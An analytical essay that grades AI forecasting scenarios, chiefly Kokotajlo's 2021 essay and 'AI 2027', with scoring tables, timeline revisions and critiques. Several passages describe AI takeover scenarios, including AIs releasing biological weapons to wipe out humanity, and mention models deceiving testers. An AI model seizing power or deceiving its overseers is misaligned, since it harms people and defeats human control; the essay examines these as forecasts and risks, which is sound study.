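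Writing forwards removes the temptation to bend events towards an ending, but it doesn't guarantee the most probable story. Suppose that next year A has a 60 per cent chance and B a 40 per cent chance. The most likely outcome after A has a 40 per cent chance, and the most likely outcome after B has a 90 per cent chance. A writer who takes the most likely step each year will choose A and end up with a story whose probability is 24 per cent (0.6 × 0.4), although the story that starts with B has a probability of 36 per cent (0.4 × 0.9).

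Kokotajlo expected the real world to diverge quickly from his story, and he often kept an implausible detail because he couldn't think of a better one. He challenged anyone who later used the errors as evidence against his judgment to produce a trajectory of their own from 2021 that was just as detailed and more accurate.

### Scoring the essay

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Jonny Spicer (2025) found 35 claims in the story's first three years and graded them on the same scale as Arb's study of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein.

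| Year described | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The share falls as the forecasts look further ahead. Spicer was most impressed by the claims that revenue would cover the cost of training within about a year, that models would not get substantially bigger in 2024, and that the largest training run by then would use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. He noticed that Kokotajlo did better on technology than on society and tended to underestimate what AI would be able to do. But Spicer spent only about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. When he had OpenAI's o3-mini grade the claims for 2022 and 2023, its marks differed from his by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. The model couldn't search the web,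 which probably explains some of the gap.

The last year the essay covers is now ending, so its later claims can be scored too. The table scores twelve of the main claims as 1 (right), ½ (partly right) or 0 (wrong).

| Claim | Year in the essay | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and revenue soon covers it | 2023 | Costs passed $100 million, and OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $2 billion | 1 |
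| The United States and China fight over chips | 2024 | US export controls began in 2022 | ½ |
| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | Factories ran late and the shortage got worse | 0 |
| AI propaganda splits the internet into ideological territories | 2024–26 | No such split | 0 |
| Developers make models run longer instead of making them bigger | 2025 | Reasoning models and agents took over | 1 |
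| AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts | 2025 | An AI did so in 2022, against people who didn't know what it was | ½ |
| Researchers tempt AIs to misbehave, then disagree about the results | 2025 | They did | 1 |
| AI assistants do serious economic work | 2026 | They do | 1 |
| AI friends play video games with their users | 2026 | Not a common product | 0 |
| Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | 2026 | More than a billion do | 1 |
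| World economic growth has not sped up | 2026 | No clear acceleration | 1 |
| Chatbots talk freely about their feelings and demand justice | 2026 | Some discuss their nature openly, but few make demands | ½ |

The total is 7½ out of 12. Choosing different claims would change the total, and several of the marks are debatable. Most of the facts come from *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview in which Kokotajlo went through the essay himself. He accepts that he was probably wrong about propaganda, though he thinks its extent is hard to measure because people who run fake accounts don't publish their results. He also concedes that he overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories.

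Smaller errors show that a detailed story has more chances to be wrong. Kokotajlo mentioned "Harris' election" in 2024 in passing, which named a candidate correctly three years early but, on the natural reading, got the winner wrong. He predicted that an AI would write most of a popular post on the forum LessWrong by 2025, and doesn't think this happened. He still claims credit for predicting that there would be no self-driving cars, but the essay says only that in 2023 they didn't seem likely any time soon. This fairly described the mood that year, but Waymo now runs a large driverless service.

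Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo "got it all right" but lists exceptions, including chip controls, Diplomacy and propaganda. Spicer's count is a better guide, because the blog's author, Scott Alexander, was by then working with Kokotajlo. But even 54 per cent is impressive for claims this specific, made more than a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had asked what the obvious next step would be after each technology, and had been lucky with the exact years. Some other well-informed people in 2021 may have expected much the same. Without year-by-year forecasts by others from that year, nobody can tell how much of the foresight was Kokotajlo's own and how much his circle already believed.

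### The missing ending

The essay stops in 2026, but Kokotajlo had started on the 2027 instalment. In a note he added after ChatGPT came out, he said that AI takes over the world in that draft, with explosive technological change following in 2027 to 2029. When he wrote the story, his median date for advanced AI was about 2029. He had found the takeover confusing to write about and published the earlier years first.

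He added the note because readers who thought advanced AI was more than twenty years away had told him the story seemed about right. He thought they had missed what it implied, since the AIs in his 2026 already had weak forms of every ability needed to speed up AI research and then seize power. A reader can therefore agree with a story's account of each year and still reject the outcome its author thinks must follow. One commenter on the note explicitly did this, expecting advanced AI only in the mid-2030s.

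### How the authors of *AI 2027* built their scenario

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used the same method on a larger scale in *AI 2027*. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, threw that version away and started again. For the plot, they drew on about 25 tabletop exercises in which people played the parts of governments and companies, and more than a hundred people commented on drafts. They then added a second, more hopeful ending that branches off from the same events.

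In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that can do AI research. By early 2027 its models have taken over programming. They speed up the search for better models, each better model speeds it up further, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. In the darker ending, the AIs release biological weapons in mid-2030 and wipe out humanity to make room for solar panels and data centres.

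The date in the title caused a lasting misunderstanding. The authors considered 2027 the mode, or most likely year, for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI as likely as not to have arrived, were later. The mode and median can differ widely. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 18 per cent in 2027, 14 per cent in 2028 and 11 per cent in 2029, and spreads the remaining 49 per cent thinly over later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, and the forecaster thinks there is a 74 per cent chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027.

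Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, described a trade-off its writers faced in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Vague statements are more likely to be true, but a detailed account gives people a specific hypothesis to examine, even if that hypothesis is unlikely. This trade-off is dangerous because the conjunction fallacy may lead readers to find the detailed version more convincing as well as more useful.

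### The authors grade themselves

Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, has regularly published comparisons of the story with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each numerical prediction a "pace of progress", where 1 means that reality is keeping up with the story and 0.5 that it is moving half as fast. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5 per cent, a rise of 2.5 points instead of the expected 13, which gives a pace of about 0.2.

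Other forecasts were more accurate. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the story. The length of programming tasks that AI could complete grew at either 0.66 or 1.04 times the predicted pace, depending on the baseline. The two results differ because the authors' original graph contained an error.

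Overall, the authors estimate that progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They averaged within each category first because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, and they didn't want one subject to dominate. Without that step, the mean of the 15 predictions is 75 per cent and the median is 84.

The authors judged most of the descriptive passages to be on schedule, including those about unreliable AI assistants that few people used and coding agents that were changing programming. These grades are weaker evidence, and the authors admit that one passage they marked as correct, on how companies train models, was already true when they wrote it. They underestimated how close the race would be. In the story, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, while the real leader in early 2026 was at most two months ahead.

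Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published another grading in August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They raised the estimated pace to between 70 and 90 per cent, partly because they dropped some old predictions that had gone badly. They found the section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, very accurate. The next section, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and puts great effort into acquiring chips, but they saw no sign that this had happened. The leading American companies also lacked the protection against hackers that OpenBrain has by then in the story.

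### A moving date

The forecasts of the final outcome have moved in both directions.

| Date of forecast | What the authors expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, with medians later |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an AI that replaces all of a company's programmers: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Little change; Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
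| November 2026 | All the authors of the update think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

The April figure comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In January, newspapers had reported that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast for the end of the world to a later date. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relays an article in The Guardian, gives his team's new dates as the early 2030s for AI that can program without help and 2034 for superintelligence. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that such articles contained substantial errors. The early 2030s was Lifland's median, while Kokotajlo's was 2029. Their website had displayed Lifland's settings by default, and they switched it to Kokotajlo's to reduce confusion.

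The latest revision came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. In August, reality had been behind the same scenario. Both findings can be true because the August figure combines many measures, while the November figure covers only the speed-up from AI, which drives the rest of the plot.

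According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company blacked out the most important evidence in their report as commercially sensitive. Outsiders therefore can't check the figure that changed the date. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the risk has grown but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He warns equally against expecting superintelligence in 2027 and against making plans that fail if it takes longer.

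### The critics

Gary Marcus called *AI 2027* a work of fiction. *AI 2027* does invent a company and its models, but calling it fiction doesn't show which step is wrong. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, was more specific. He told The Guardian that for such a scenario to come true, AI would need many more practical skills that work in a messy world, and that the world's inertia would delay complete social change. His point about practical skills resembles Ramez Naam's finding that AI has progressed more slowly on real office work than on tests. One possible reply is that the plot at first needs only AI research to speed up, and that research at an AI company is unusually well suited to AI. Murray's objection applies more to the later stage, when the machines have to build factories and robots.

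The most damaging technical criticism concerned the forecasting model published with the story. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a physicist who writes as titotal objected to the assumption that the length of task AI can complete will double faster and faster. If the first doubling takes five months and each one after that takes 10 per cent less time than the last, then infinitely many doublings fit into

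5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

The curve therefore reaches infinity in about four years whether today's AI can manage tasks that take a minute or a day. The predicted date depends much more on the curve's assumed shape than on the data. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that people disagree strongly about this assumption and that it can lead to vastly different predictions. They now give most weight to a different measure.

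Stories written to forecast can also be criticized for influencing what they predict. Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert describe AGI as a fiction that operates inside technology, because companies and researchers plan around it as if it were already a fact. *AI 2027* may have had some of this effect. JD Vance, the US vice-president, appeared to allude to it in May 2025 when he discussed the AI arms race between the US and China. If governments race because they read such a story, its prediction of a race will come true without having been a good forecast.

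### Claims, path and date

A scenario of this kind contains individual claims that anyone can check, a chain of causes that connects them, and a date for the final outcome. Each of these can be right or wrong separately.

| | Single claims | Causal path | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 looks like* | 19 of 35 right for 2022 to 2024 | Right about the move from chatbots to agents; wrong about how agents would learn, and about politics | AI takeover in 2027 (in the unpublished draft): not yet due |
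| *AI 2027* | Numbers moving at 70 to 90% of the predicted pace by August 2026 | AI is speeding up AI research; no merged Chinese project | Superintelligence by the end of 2027: not yet due |

A story can predict an event correctly but be wrong about what it leads to. In the 2021 essay, researchers train language models on Diplomacy and other games, and the models become useful agents through the skills they learn. An AI did learn to play Diplomacy well in 2022, three years earlier than predicted, but this had little to do with later agents. Those agents arrived when the essay predicted, but they learned from problems in mathematics, programming and web research. A reader who counted the Diplomacy prediction as a success in 2022 would have gained false confidence in the essay's account of how useful agents would develop.

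A story can also predict the right events in the right order but get the dates wrong. If everything in *AI 2027* happens in the same order at 65 per cent of the speed, each year of the story takes about eighteen months. The rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which fills 2027 in the story, would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Readers would still have learned a great deal about which dangers to prepare for, despite the wrong dates.

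The final outcome is the hardest part to judge from the early results. Kokotajlo told Collier that *AI 2027* covers fewer years than his first essay but more technological revolutions. His record of forecasting the step from chatbots to agents is therefore only moderate evidence of how well he can forecast the step from agents to superintelligence, which nobody has seen.

### Asking a language model for a story

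In the 2024 paper *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories Set in the Future About the Past*, Van Pham and Scott Cunningham, two economists at Baylor University, found that ChatGPT could apparently make better predictions by telling stories. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021 and so should not have included the events of 2022.

The economists Pham and Cunningham asked GPT-4 directly who would win an Oscar in 2022, and also asked it to write a scene in which a family watches the ceremony on television as the presenter reads out the nominees and names the winner. They made each request 100 times. GPT-4 named the right winner in 42 per cent of the stories for Best Actress and 100 per cent for Best Actor, its lowest and highest rates in the acting categories. It did badly on Best Picture. Direct requests were much less successful. They also had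 it write speeches in which Jerome Powell, the head of the US central bank, looked back on inflation and unemployment, and this too worked better than asking for a forecast.

Pham and Cunningham suggest that storytelling lets the model combine learned information more freely. A more mundane possibility is that a story gets around OpenAI's training, which made its models cautious about predicting the future, so that direct requests often produced a disclaimer. In that case, the story made the model more likely to guess but gave it no new information. Some information from 2022 may also have reached the models after the official cut-off, when OpenAI refined them with human feedback.

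The numbers are also weaker evidence than they look, because a hundred answers to the same question measure the model's consistency on a single event. A model that always picks the favourite will score either 100 per cent or zero on an award, depending on whether the favourite wins, and Will Smith was the favourite for Best Actor. With only a handful of awards, a few lucky picks could account for the result.

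Later tests used many more events. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Janna Lu, 2025) tested several models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models were less accurate when asked to write the forecast as fiction than when asked directly for a probability. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 ways of wording a request and found that most made little difference. These prompts weren't mainly about stories, but the result makes it less likely that rewording alone could greatly improve a forecast. The 2024 effect seems to have depended on models that were reluctant to answer.

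### Stories beside trends and probabilities

Some forecasters make the same kind of prediction as scenario writers, but without a story. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten claims for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of 69 claims made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed, which gives a score of 57 per cent if partial successes get half credit. By the same rule, Kokotajlo's 35 claims from 2021 score 67 per cent, although some of them were made three years ahead. This doesn't show that stories are more accurate, because different people graded the two sets and nobody matched the claims for difficulty; one of Kokotajlo's claims for 2022, "The hype is building", was fairly easy to get right.

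It is better to compare forecasts of the same quantity made with and without a story. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which people forecast the year's AI progress without writing a story. They expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88 per cent by the end of 2025, but it reached 81. *AI 2027* was also too optimistic about this test. The narrative made little difference to accuracy here. Survey respondents also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half, an error in the same direction as the errors reported in Todd's review, *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

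A forecast written as an essay rather than a story can also get the date or the politics wrong. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) extended trends in computing power and concluded that AGI by 2027 was plausible. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its eight major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fade, and this error matters to the essay's argument about competition between countries. The scorecard also lists in advance the evidence that would reverse each verdict, which makes a later miss harder to excuse.

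Trend extrapolation has the advantage that readers can see which assumption produces the date. Lifland and colleagues offer a simple example based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. The time until AI can replace the programmers is

months = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

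Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Reaching the target would then take 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, it would take 15 months, until November 2027. A reader who distrusts the surveys can use another number. Stories are hard to adjust this way because changing one event may require rewriting everything after it.

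But the formula describes only how fast programming improves. It gives a forecaster no reason to consider that a government might step in, that a model might deceive its testers, or that users might start asking chatbots about their feelings. Kokotajlo told Collier that he thought of the last possibility only because he had reached 2026 in his story and had to decide what people would be talking about. He regards scenarios as a complement to ordinary forecasting, because writing one can show him that an outcome he had dismissed follows from reasonable steps, or that there is a gap in the steps leading to one he expected.

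His group combines the methods by writing a detailed trajectory, later measuring how fast reality has moved compared with the story, and adjusting the remaining dates. In August the story, slowed to 75 per cent of its original speed, pointed to automated programming in mid-2027, while three extrapolations, from uplift, revenue and task length, pointed to a later date. Kokotajlo mostly followed the extrapolations but made his forecast one month earlier because of the story. The agreement between the three extrapolations is less reassuring than it seems, because the same person chose the settings for all of them, and the authors acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

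Lifland also adjusts his forecast for errors nobody has found. When *AI 2027* came out, the group's model gave December 2028 as his median date for a superhuman programmer, but he chose 2030. He later thought his date looked better than the model's.

A single story can't show whether a surprise favours it over the alternatives, so the combination works best with at least two. Suppose that a forecaster gives a fast scenario a 30 per cent chance and a slow one 70 per cent. Before the year begins, the forecaster judges that AI will double the speed of research at a leading company with 60 per cent probability in the fast scenario and 20 per cent in the slow one. If the doubling happens, the chance of the fast scenario becomes

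(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.56

The stories supply the possibilities and explain why the speed of research matters. How far the news should change the forecast depends on the probabilities, which the forecaster has to write down before the news arrives, because afterwards it is easy to believe that the story that came true was always the likelier one. *AI 2027* promised thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios, which could provide the rival stories that Kokotajlo's first essay lacked.
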